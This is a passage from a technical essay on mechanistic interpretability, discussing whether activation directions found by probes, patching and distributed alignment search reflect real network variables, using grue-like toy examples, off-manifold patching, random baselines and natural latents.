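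A search that looks only for directions could miss some features. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) mentions schemes in which a feature corresponds to an angle or a magnitude instead. Other researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside language models, and numbers arranged along a helix. On a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single direction corresponds to "one day later".

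Researchers had the same argument about probes. A powerful enough probe can learn to compute the variable itself, so its success doesn't necessarily show that the network computed it. Researchers proposed subtracting the probe's score on arbitrary labels, plotting accuracy against complexity, and measuring how short a description of the probe and its errors can be, but none of these settled the matter. Probes only read activations, and intervening on the activations was supposed to avoid the problem, but an intervention that relies on a flexible enough alignment map has the same problem.

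The simplicity of the map might measure how natural a variable is, but it has some of the same problems as Lewis's chains of definability. Simplicity depends on the starting coordinates, and there is no obvious cutoff. In a transformer, though, the starting coordinates are less arbitrary than Goodman's choice of colour words. Later components read the residual stream through matrices, so they can pick up a variable laid out along a line in a single step. They would need much more computation to use a variable that takes an eight-layer map to extract.

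This suggests judging a map by how much of the computation it leaves to the network. If an equally complex map could compute the variable directly from the input, the map's success shows only that the activation preserves the input. In the colour example, the hidden layer is a copy of the input, so the map computes grue by itself. If a much simpler map is enough at some layer, earlier layers have probably done part of the computation. The second and third experiments support this use of simplicity, because rotations picked out the algorithm researchers had trained into the network and roughly tracked a language model's learning. But this criterion is only a matter of degree, and a layer can do part of the computation by accident, as a layer with random weights did for name position.

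Some recent work looks for further constraints. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to explore which mappings to allow, and the experiment with new names supports this view. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may fit one network. The evidence may leave many of them open, in which case allowing fewer kinds of explanation helps. Or the network may contain several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour, in which case researchers need more targeted interventions. The paper also recommends comparing every result with one from a randomised network.

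### Whether linear maps are safe

In the colour example, no linear map can do what the table does. With a linear map, a patch changes the network's first number by a fixed weighted sum of the differences between source and base. When the base is object 4, with hidden state (0, 0), patching from object 2, at (1, 0), or object 3, at (0, 1), must raise the first number above 0.5, because both objects are bleen. Object 1, at (1, 1), differs from the base by the sum of those two differences, so patching from it raises the first number above 1, and the network outputs "green". But the algorithm predicts "blue", because object 1 is grue.

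It doesn't follow that linear maps exclude grue-like variables in general. Add a third hidden unit that computes max(0, colour + date − 1), which is 1 only for objects that are green and early. Then

grue = 1 − colour − date + 2 × (third unit)

for all four objects. Grue now varies along a straight line, even if nothing later in the network reads the third unit. A patch along this line would still need the right effect on the answer, but linearity no longer prevents a search from detecting grue.

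Bleen has the form "A or B but not both", where A is "blue" and B is "late". This is called exclusive or (XOR), and grue is its negation. Whether an XOR can be read along a single direction in a layer depends on the geometry of the activations for four cases, which are neither, A alone, B alone and both. If A and B each add a fixed vector to the activation, the four points form a parallelogram. Along any direction, the coordinates for "neither" and "both" then have the same sum as those for "A alone" and "B alone", so no cutoff can separate the first pair from the second. If the four points do not lie in one plane, some direction separates the two pairs exactly. Non-linear units, even with random weights, tend to bend the parallelogram out of its plane, and a wide layer has many of them. In practice, each case produces a cloud of activations, so the bend must also be large compared with the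 spread of the clouds.

This became a practical question through a search for a language model's knowledge. Contrast-consistent search, introduced in 2022, poses each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trains a probe without telling it which is right. If the probe gives the two versions the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, the loss is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The loss is zero when one probability is 1 and the other is 0, as they would be for a probe that detects truth. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that arbitrary features of a question satisfy this loss equally well. For example, the loss is also zero if the probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question mentions a lake, and the reverse when it doesn't. If a probe that detects truth is changed to swap its two probabilities whenever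 the question mentions a lake, the loss stays the same, but the result is a grue-like probe that is right about all questions except those that mention lakes. In one experiment, they added one of two random words to the end of each prompt, and the search often found a probe that detected which word was there instead of the intended feature.

The proof allows any function of the question, but the method normally uses linear probes, so it matters which features these probes can read. In a 2024 post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Sam Marks reported that linear probes on a Llama 2 model could often read the XOR of two apparently unrelated features. This makes Goodman's puzzle a problem for probes. If B is false throughout the training data, "A" and "A or B but not both" have the same value on every example, because they differ only when B is true. A set of 100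 basic features has 4,950 pairwise XORs. Probes still often transfer to new data, perhaps because basic features usually produce larger differences in the activations than their XORs do, so training finds them first.

More recent work concerns interventions instead of probes. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues prove that invertible linear maps can also align a network with an algorithm it doesn't implement. The map joins two unrelated directions, as in their example of gender controlling the verb. The inputs must form two tight, well-separated groups along one direction, and the map amplifies the difference between the groups enough to change the answer through the other direction. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector in its definition of representation. A limit like this would block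 some of the amplification, but not all such alignments, because *Parasite Features* also proves a version of the theorem for rotations, under stricter assumptions.

Their most realistic example is two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of these sums right. The hypothesised variable records whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so patching the carry variable from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to align this variable using rotations. The new search first rotated the activation, then applied an invertible linear map to just two of the coordinates and patched one of them. This small increase in flexibility was enough to produce the predicted changes.

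To see how the patch worked, the researchers moved activations to points across the two-dimensional plane that the search had found and recorded the model's answers. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer rose or fell by ten when activations moved along the other. The researchers repeated the test for grammatical number, which Pythia 1B does use to choose a verb. The singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

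Removing the plane from Llama's activation reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points, so the drop was slightly larger than chance would suggest. Its small size suggests that the model hardly depends on the plane, but this is not conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The same kind of map could also use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no ordinary method of addition would do. This result is harder to reconcile with a real carry variable.

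## Whether the patched states are ones the network produces

In the toy network, patching along the illusory direction sets the second hidden unit to 2, although every input leaves it at 0. One possible criterion is that a variable is natural only if we can change it without leaving the set of states that real inputs produce. A direction that works only by putting the network into a state it never reaches would then be gerrymandered.

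The toy network shows that this criterion is hard to state well. The following calculation is not from any of the papers. Every input t produces the hidden state (t, 0, t), so the natural states lie on a line. The table shows patches from a source x′ into a base x.

| Patch along | New state | State for x = 1, x′ = 5 | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| the third unit | (x, 0, x′) | (1, 0, 5) | 2.83 |
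| the illusory direction | ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) | (3, 2, 1) | 2.45 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (x′, 0, x′) | (5, 0, 5) | 0 |

All three patches give the output 5, but only the last one stays on the line, and it is equivalent to patching the whole state. Patching along a direction at right angles to the line also stays on it, but only because it changes nothing. A criterion that requires patched states to lie exactly on the line therefore rejects the third unit, even though that unit carries the input to the output. Tolerating small departures doesn't help, because patching the illusory direction gives a state closer to the line than patching the third unit does.

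Wu and colleagues call this line the "data-induced submanifold" and write that interchange interventions stay on it by construction. That is true of whole-state patching but not of patching a single unit. Each number in (1, 0, 5) comes from a real input, but no input produces all three together.

A looser criterion requires only that each unit, taken separately, stay within its usual range. If inputs run from 0 to 10, the first and third units range from 0 to 10, and the second is always 0. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), which passes, and the illusory patch gives (3, 2, 1), which fails. That seems right, but the results reverse on the rotated axes that Makelov and colleagues describe, where an input x produces (0.71x, −1.22x, 0). On those axes the illusory patch gives (3.54, −1.22, 0), which passes because every coordinate is in its usual range. Patching the original third unit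 gives (0.71, −4.49, 2.31), which fails because the last coordinate is 0 for every input.

### Boxes, and grue again

Satchel Grant and colleagues prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* when patching any set of coordinates from one natural state into another always gives a natural state, meaning one the network produces. This happens only if the natural states include every combination of the values that the coordinates take separately. A convex set of natural states meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. If the set is a disc, a patched state can lie 1.41 times the radius from the centre. Checking each unit's range tests only whether a patched state lies in the smallest such box around the natural states, and that box depends on the choice of axes.

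Some grue-like variables pass even the strict criterion. In the earlier colour network, the hidden state records an object's colour and whether someone examines it early or late. All four combinations of colour and time occur, and so do all four combinations of grue or bleen with early or late. A blue, late object is grue. If we patch in "bleen" from a blue, early object, the hidden state should become (1, 0), the state of a green, late object, because a bleen object examined late is green. The network then answers "green", as the algorithm that uses grue predicts.

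All 16 patches work this way, so grue has an IIA of 100% without the network entering an unnatural state. The alignment map is much simpler than the earlier lookup table, since it only swaps 0 and 1 in the colour number for late objects. When colour and date vary independently, requiring patched states to be natural gives no reason to prefer green to grue.

### How far common interventions go

Grant and colleagues compared natural activations with ones altered by three common methods. One adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. Another replaces the activation with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using a few active features at a time. The third is a version of DAS for large models. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance the altered activations would have to move to match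 the natural ones. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the baseline distance between natural activations. Grant and colleagues don't conclude that the methods are invalid.

Steering, which adds a fixed vector to an activation to change a model's behaviour, can move activations much further. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied steering vectors that produced 54% and 82% of a reference effect in two language models. These vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change between source and target activations. Steering at the natural scale had little effect.

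Some researchers check for this problem. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its patched activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were between 0.91 and 1.10 times their length. But natural activations at the same position usually have a similarity above 0.997 with each other, so a small movement along a dormant direction would hardly affect this measure. The study has better evidence from a control, in which interventions at the next token moved the activations about as far but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence. General disruption is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the control doesn't exclude a dormant direction at the original position.

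### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural states harmless to many claims if it has no effect on later computation, for example because it lies in the null space of the next weight matrix. It can be pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that is inactive in natural states.

They illustrate the second case with a network that puts an input in class A if its three hidden units add up to more than 0. Each class has two natural states. The patch adds the difference between the class averages to each class-B state.

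| State | Hidden units | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| first natural A | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| second natural A | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| both natural B | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| first B after the patch | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| second B after the patch | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A, but the first works through a unit that is inactive on every natural state. Such a patch can also have delayed effects. In an extended version of the network, changing the context can put the patched state in a third class even when natural states stay in their usual class.

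Grant and colleagues then move the patched state to the nearest point between the two natural A states. The answer no longer changes, which they take to confirm that the departure caused the change. But that point is halfway between the A states, and no input produces it. Its hidden units add up to 0, so the network doesn't put it in class A. The same correction also cancels the second patch, which used an ordinary unit, so it doesn't single out the hidden pathway.

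They stress that harm depends on the claim, so the same departure can be harmless for one claim and harmful for another. Both disputed patches in the toy network are examples. The states (1, 0, 5) and (3, 2, 1) differ from the natural state (5, 0, 5) only by vectors that the output weights map to zero, so both departures count as harmless to the output. But both patches also activate something normally inactive. The illusory patch activates the second unit, and patching the third unit moves the state along (−1, 0, 1), a direction that affects the output and on which every natural state has the value 0. Only a rule that counts units but not directions as hidden pathways separates the two patches.

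### Training patches to land on natural states

One remedy is to train for natural states directly. Grant and colleagues use a counterfactual latent loss, which Grant had introduced earlier. After a patch, the hypothesised algorithm specifies the value each variable should have. The researcher averages natural activations with those values and penalises the patched activation for its distance from that average. (CDAS, by contrast, compares only outputs.) For a patched activation ĥ and an average h, the loss is

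½|ĥ − h|² − ½ cos(ĥ, h)

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding a small amount of this loss to the usual DAS loss reduced the earth mover's distance without reducing IIA. The other test used artificial activations with two relevant dimensions and 16 noise dimensions. Training on behaviour alone gave a distance of 0.032 along the relevant dimensions and an IIA of 99.7%. Training only on a version of the new loss restricted to those dimensions gave a distance of 0.007 and an IIA of 99.88%.

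The two results had almost the same accuracy, but Grant and colleagues found a reason to prefer the second in transfer to a new set of classes. Across 30 trained maps, the distance in training explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes, and each extra 0.01 of distance predicted accuracy about 0.3 percentage points lower. This is a small effect in a very simple setting, and they acknowledge that their loss function doesn't specifically target pernicious departures. In the toy network, it would favour (1, 0, 1)/√2 over the third unit, because only patching along that direction produces (5, 0, 5).

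Averages can also be unnatural when the natural states lie on a curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven answers, which form a loop. Moving the activation along this loop took the model's answer through the days in order, while moving it in a straight line between two days made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also finds that steering in a straight line tends to produce predictions unlike the model's natural ones.

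Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in reverse, searching for activations that would make the outputs change naturally. The activations they found followed the curve, which is good evidence that the shape of the natural states affects the model's behaviour. But each of these interventions replaces the whole activation at the chosen place, so the results show how to change the day smoothly but don't identify which part of the activation encodes it.

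### Why staying close is not enough

A patch along a single direction never moves the activation further than the distance between the base and the source. If Δ is the source minus the base and v is the unit vector in the patched direction, the patch adds (v·Δ)v, which is at most as long as Δ. The patched state also lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from the base to the source, because the change the patch makes is perpendicular to the change it leaves out. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a learned patch can therefore activate a hidden pathway without exceeding the scale of natural differences. In the toy network, the base and source are 5.66 apart, the illusory patch moves the state by 2.83, and patching the third unit moves it by 4.

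Liu and Chen tested whether a patch's distance from the natural activations can warn that it relies on a hidden pathway, using language models in which they had planted such pathways. Among patches that gave the expected answer, they compared those that needed a planted pathway with those that didn't. On the task of choosing "he" or "she", they used two standard measures of distance. When one patch was drawn at random from each group, the one that needed the pathway was the more distant only 21% to 46% of the time, depending on the model and the type of pathway, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They suggest that a small change to the activations can be enough to open a pathway, while changing the answer by the ordinary route often takes a larger one.

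Looking at what happened later in the network worked better. They repeated each patch while keeping every later MLP neuron they monitored within its range on natural inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. For pathways that pushed neurons outside their ranges, this test ranked a random pair correctly at least 82% of the time. They then built pathways that changed 128 neurons together while keeping each one in range, and the figure fell to between 39% and 70% in the three larger models. This is the same problem as with boxes, since every value is normal and only the combination is new. When they first projected the neurons onto nearby natural combinations, the figure rose to between 73% and 85% in several cases, but only from 39% to 48% for one model on the "he" or "she" task.

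In GPT-2, Liu and Chen also added a penalty to DAS for unnatural activity in later layers. On the same task, the share of successful patches that relied mainly on the out-of-range pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on planted pathways, even with the penalty.

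### Conditions that never occur naturally

Experiments often create conditions that would not otherwise occur, which is much of their value. Turning a barometer's needle by hand, for example, breaks its usual link with the air pressure and shows that the needle doesn't cause storms. Someone who only ever saw the needle and the pressure change together could not learn this.

The same is true of the toy network. Its first and third units are equal on every input. Setting the units to (5, 0, 1) gives an output of 1, and setting them to (1, 0, 5) gives 5, so the output depends on the third unit and not the first. Neither state is natural, so the strict criterion would exclude the experiments that show this. Grant and colleagues similarly note that a researcher may want to move an activation within a null space to check that doing so has no effect.

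Causal claims also cover states the network doesn't produce on its own. The effect of a patch is just as real when the patched state is unnatural. An unnatural state counts only against a further conclusion about how the network works without patching.

That conclusion depends more on whether later parts of the network respond to the patch as they ordinarily do than on whether the patched state is natural. Shih and colleagues propose a similar condition, that a later computation must use the edited value as it would use the state the edit is supposed to represent. In (1, 0, 5), the third unit passes on a 5 exactly as it does when the input is 5. In (3, 2, 1), the output depends on a connection from the second unit that never carries anything on real inputs. But this comparison treats the units as separate parts, which is justified for neurons in an MLP layer and not for residual stream coordinates.

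## Signs that training formed a direction and that the network uses it

### Writers and readers

If a network carries a variable along some direction, an earlier component must write the variable there and a later one must read it. For the name task, Wang and colleagues had already proposed that the S-inhibition heads write the position signal and the name movers read it. Makelov and colleagues used this proposal to check the direction that DAS had found in the residual stream after layer 8.

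The first test was whether the name mover heads could read the trained direction. An attention head decides which tokens to attend to by multiplying the residual stream by a query matrix, so a direction that this matrix maps to zero can't affect the choice. The query matrices of the three main name movers have a combined row space that covers 192 of the 768 dimensions. The part of the trained direction inside this space has a length of 0.91, compared with about 0.5 for a random direction. Patching along that part alone kept most of the direction's effect (127.5% against 140.7%). Patching along the remainder reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 13.9%, presumably because other heads read some of it.

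The researchers also calculated which direction most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the trained direction was 0.78, while two random directions typically score about 0.03. This agreement is good evidence because the search for the trained direction used only the model's predictions, not its attention.

The residual stream is the sum of its components' outputs, so measuring each component's contribution along a direction shows which components write to it. When Makelov and colleagues measured these contributions at the last token, only those of the S-inhibition heads differed between the two name orders. This distinguishes the residual-stream direction from the one in MLP layer 8, because that layer sends the name movers a signal about name order only when someone patches it.

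A direction's writer and reader may be connected to different parts of it, so finding each separately isn't enough. In the example from *Parasite Features* where gender seems to control the verb, earlier layers write the gender half of the direction and later layers read the number half. The residual-stream direction avoids this problem because most of its effect remains after removing the part that the name movers don't read.

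Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that even this direction has a larger effect than the whole state. The components that write to and read from it support the claim that the network carries name position along roughly this direction, but they don't justify treating the full 140.7% as the network's own effect. The method also requires researchers to have already identified the relevant components, which they rarely have when a search begins.

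### New inputs and new conditions

A direction that works only on its training examples probably fits accidental features of them. Success on new examples rules this out, but little else. For example, the direction in MLP layer 8 had its 46.7% effect on new names and sentence patterns, even though it relies on a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

The algebra of the patch explains why. For a direction made of a disconnected part n and a dormant part d, the patch adds ½(n·a − n·b) W_out d to the layer's output. The vector W_out d is the same for every sentence, and n·a − n·b is nonzero whenever the two name orders differ. Neither depends on which names or objects the sentence contains.

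New inputs are more useful when they separate features that the training pairs kept together. In the gender example, suppose gender is 0 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and number is 0 for singular and 1 for plural. Patching along the direction halfway between the gender and number axes moves the number coordinate by half the sum of the changes in gender and number. Patching from "the woman" into "the man" therefore moves it half a unit towards the plural. Patching from "the woman" into "the men" doesn't move it, because gender rises by 1 and number falls by 1. A test set with only singular subjects would not reveal this difference, however many new nouns it included.

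Makelov and colleagues also studied the position signal outside the name task. They selected passages of web text where the signal was especially high or low, and examined how removing it changed the name movers' attention and the model's predictions. Such a test can show whether a direction has a consistent role in the text the model was trained on, rather than only in sentences built for an experiment.

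But failure on new inputs doesn't prove that a direction is gerrymandered. Dong notes that probably all high-level causes have different effects in different contexts. Biodiversity, for example, tends to go with stable ecosystems, but two habitats with the same biodiversity may differ in stability because their species interact differently. Biodiversity can still be a good causal variable for comparing habitats whose species interact in similar ways. Similarly, a network might use one direction for one sentence construction and a different direction for another.

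### Random networks as a baseline

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls any case where a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism, such as a network with random weights, a "dead salmon".

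The paper turns this into a statistical test. One applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomised ones, and scores each result in the same way. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. For a direction found by DAS, each randomised network needs its own search, because the test concerns what the search can find.

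The choice of baseline can change the conclusion considerably. In one experiment, linear probes read the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, an older language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised versions of the model. Probes for parts of speech beat the randomised versions only in the middle layers. In a third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. Probes on the initial word vectors explained about 45% of the variation, and they still explained about 38% after the vectors had passed through layers with random weights. Probes on the trained model's final layers explained clearly more than that 38%.

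These results show how much of a score is due to training, but not whether the network uses the information. A word's part of speech may be readable from the initial word vectors and remain readable after layers with random weights, and later trained components may still depend on it. Training may also form a representation that the rest of the network doesn't use.

Researchers also have to decide what to randomise. They can replace all the weights or only those of a single block, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained network, and each tests something different. Makelov and colleagues used a random MLP layer as a local baseline, and the real layer failed to beat it, though a comparison with only one random layer isn't a full significance test. If they had randomised all of GPT-2 instead, the baseline would have had no working name movers to read the signal, and the direction in the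 real layer might well have beaten it. That would have shown that training mattered somewhere in the network, but not that it had formed a position variable in layer 8.

Even a local baseline may reveal too little about a particular place in the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz observe that comparisons with random networks don't show whether whole-state patching produces the effect there. They also cite a finding by Arora and colleagues that DAS produces effects even in a newly initialised network.

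A direction can also beat every random baseline while a rival explanation does equally well. *The Dead Salmons* illustrates this with a system that copies an input X, either 0 or 1, into two components A and B, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. An explanation that keeps only A and sets B to 0 reproduces every output, and so does one that keeps only B and sets A to 0. The two are equally simple, so simplicity can't decide between them, but intervening on the components shows that both are incomplete. For example, setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the real system's output to 1, whereas the explanation that keeps only B predicts 0. Only the explanation that includes both components predicts the results of all such interventions.

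### Separately trained networks

If two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights develop the same variable, that variable is less likely to be an accident of one training run. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four language models trained in the same setting and finds striking agreement in their large-scale structure. The structure comes from a statistical measure that relates the models' attention heads to different kinds of token, such as spaces. The models also differed in some ways, and the researchers did not investigate why.

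It is harder to say when two networks share a direction. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, so researchers can't directly compare the numbers that define a direction in one network with those in another. They have to compare what the directions do, for example by checking whether components with similar roles write to and read from them.

Even in a single network, a method may return different directions each time. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that when sparse autoencoders were trained on the same model from different random starting points, fewer than 4% of the features had a close match in the other run. Features that don't recur aren't necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that unstable features individually had little effect on the model's predictions but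 belonged to low-dimensional subspaces that did recur. In a synthetic test where they knew the true features, the autoencoders could recover such a subspace without agreeing on the directions within it. A search for one direction may also return different results each time if the network uses a plane.

Testing whether a direction recurs across separately trained networks would not exclude the direction in MLP layer 8. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a direction should exist wherever an unused MLP layer lies between components that write a signal and components that read it. If the networks all develop this arrangement, they will all contain such directions. These directions might then recur because of the architecture and the surrounding heads, not because training formed them in the layer.

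### Variables that many parts share

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give a mathematical account of why different minds might arrive at the same variables. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob chose.

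Suppose the observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. A variable is a natural latent over these parts if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know the variable, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: we can work out the variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two well-separated regions of the gas have the same temperature, so we can measure it in either one. Once we know the temperature, the detailed motion of molecules in one region gives us no more information about the other.

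Wentworth and Lorell prove that any variable meeting the first condition, mediation, determines any variable meeting the second, redundancy. Whatever the two parts have in common must pass through the mediating variable, and a redundant variable contains only what they have in common. For example, if someone flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000, the bias mediates between the batches. The side that comes up more often is nearly always the same in both batches, so it is approximately redundant, and anyone who knows the bias can nearly always predict it.

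If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of any mediating variable Bob might use. The converse also holds, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, since each trivially mediates between the two. For Alice's variable to be a function of both choices, each part must reveal it. The theorems also have approximate versions, which matter because exact natural latents are rare and some systems have no interesting ones.

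This gives a possible reason to prefer green to grue. Suppose several pieces of an emerald each reveal its colour but not the date. Colour is then a natural latent over the pieces, but grue is not, because no piece reveals it. If every piece also reveals the date, the pair of colour and date is a natural latent, and so is the pair of grue and date, because the two pairs contain exactly the same information. The theorems therefore determine which information the parts share, but they don't determine which variables one should use to describe it.

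A similar limit applies to directions. In the toy network, the first and third units both equal the input x, so x is a natural latent over those two units. The coordinate along the illusory direction is x/√2 on every input, so it carries the same information. Whether a variable is a natural latent depends on how the values vary together, so this criterion can't distinguish two directions that always vary together but have different roles in the computation. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence from neural networks, such as successful merging of different models, which motivates their theory but doesn't test whether any particular direction is a natural latent. Their theorems also assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the observations into parts.

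### One projection, several effects

Interventions can distinguish the two directions in the toy network. Dong calls a variable like total cholesterol heterogeneous, because different ways of setting it to the same value have significantly different effects. The coordinate along the illusory direction is also heterogeneous, because it adds the first two hidden units and only the second affects the output.

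For the input 1, the hidden state is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. If this coordinate is raised to its value for the input 5, the first two units must add up to 5. Raising only the first unit, to 5, leaves the output at 1, while raising only the second, to 4, changes it to 9. The patch raises both by 2 and gives 5. The coordinate's value alone therefore doesn't determine the output, and the patch gives the predicted output because it divides the change equally between the two units.

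One can estimate the same spread for the direction in MLP layer 8, whose row-space part has a length of about 0.75. Moving only along the null-space part can produce the desired coordinate with no effect. Producing it by moving only along the row-space part requires moving 1/0.75², or about 1.8, times as far along that part as the patch does. If the effect grows in proportion, it would be about 83% instead of 46.7%, so the same coordinate could occur with any effect from zero to 83%.

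A single definite effect doesn't show that the network uses a variable. If the toy network had only its first two units, activating the second would still have a definite effect on the output, but no input would activate it. The criterion therefore needs supporting evidence about what writes to a direction.

It also depends on which changes count as different ways of setting the variable. On the original axes, one can raise the third unit to 5 only by changing that unit. On the rotated axes described by Makelov and colleagues, the third unit is a combination of a disconnected axis and a dormant one, so moving along either can raise it. The table compares both cases, starting from the state (1, 0, 1).

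| Variable to set | What changes | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| illusory coordinate | first unit only | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| illusory coordinate | second unit only | (1, 4, 1) | 9 |
| third unit | disconnected rotated axis only | (3, −2, 5) | 1 |
| third unit | dormant rotated axis only | (−3, 4, 5) | 13 |

On the rotated axes, the illusory direction is a single axis with one definite effect when the other axes stay fixed, and the third unit is the heterogeneous variable. So the criterion counts against the illusory direction only if we already have a reason to treat the original units as the network's separate parts.
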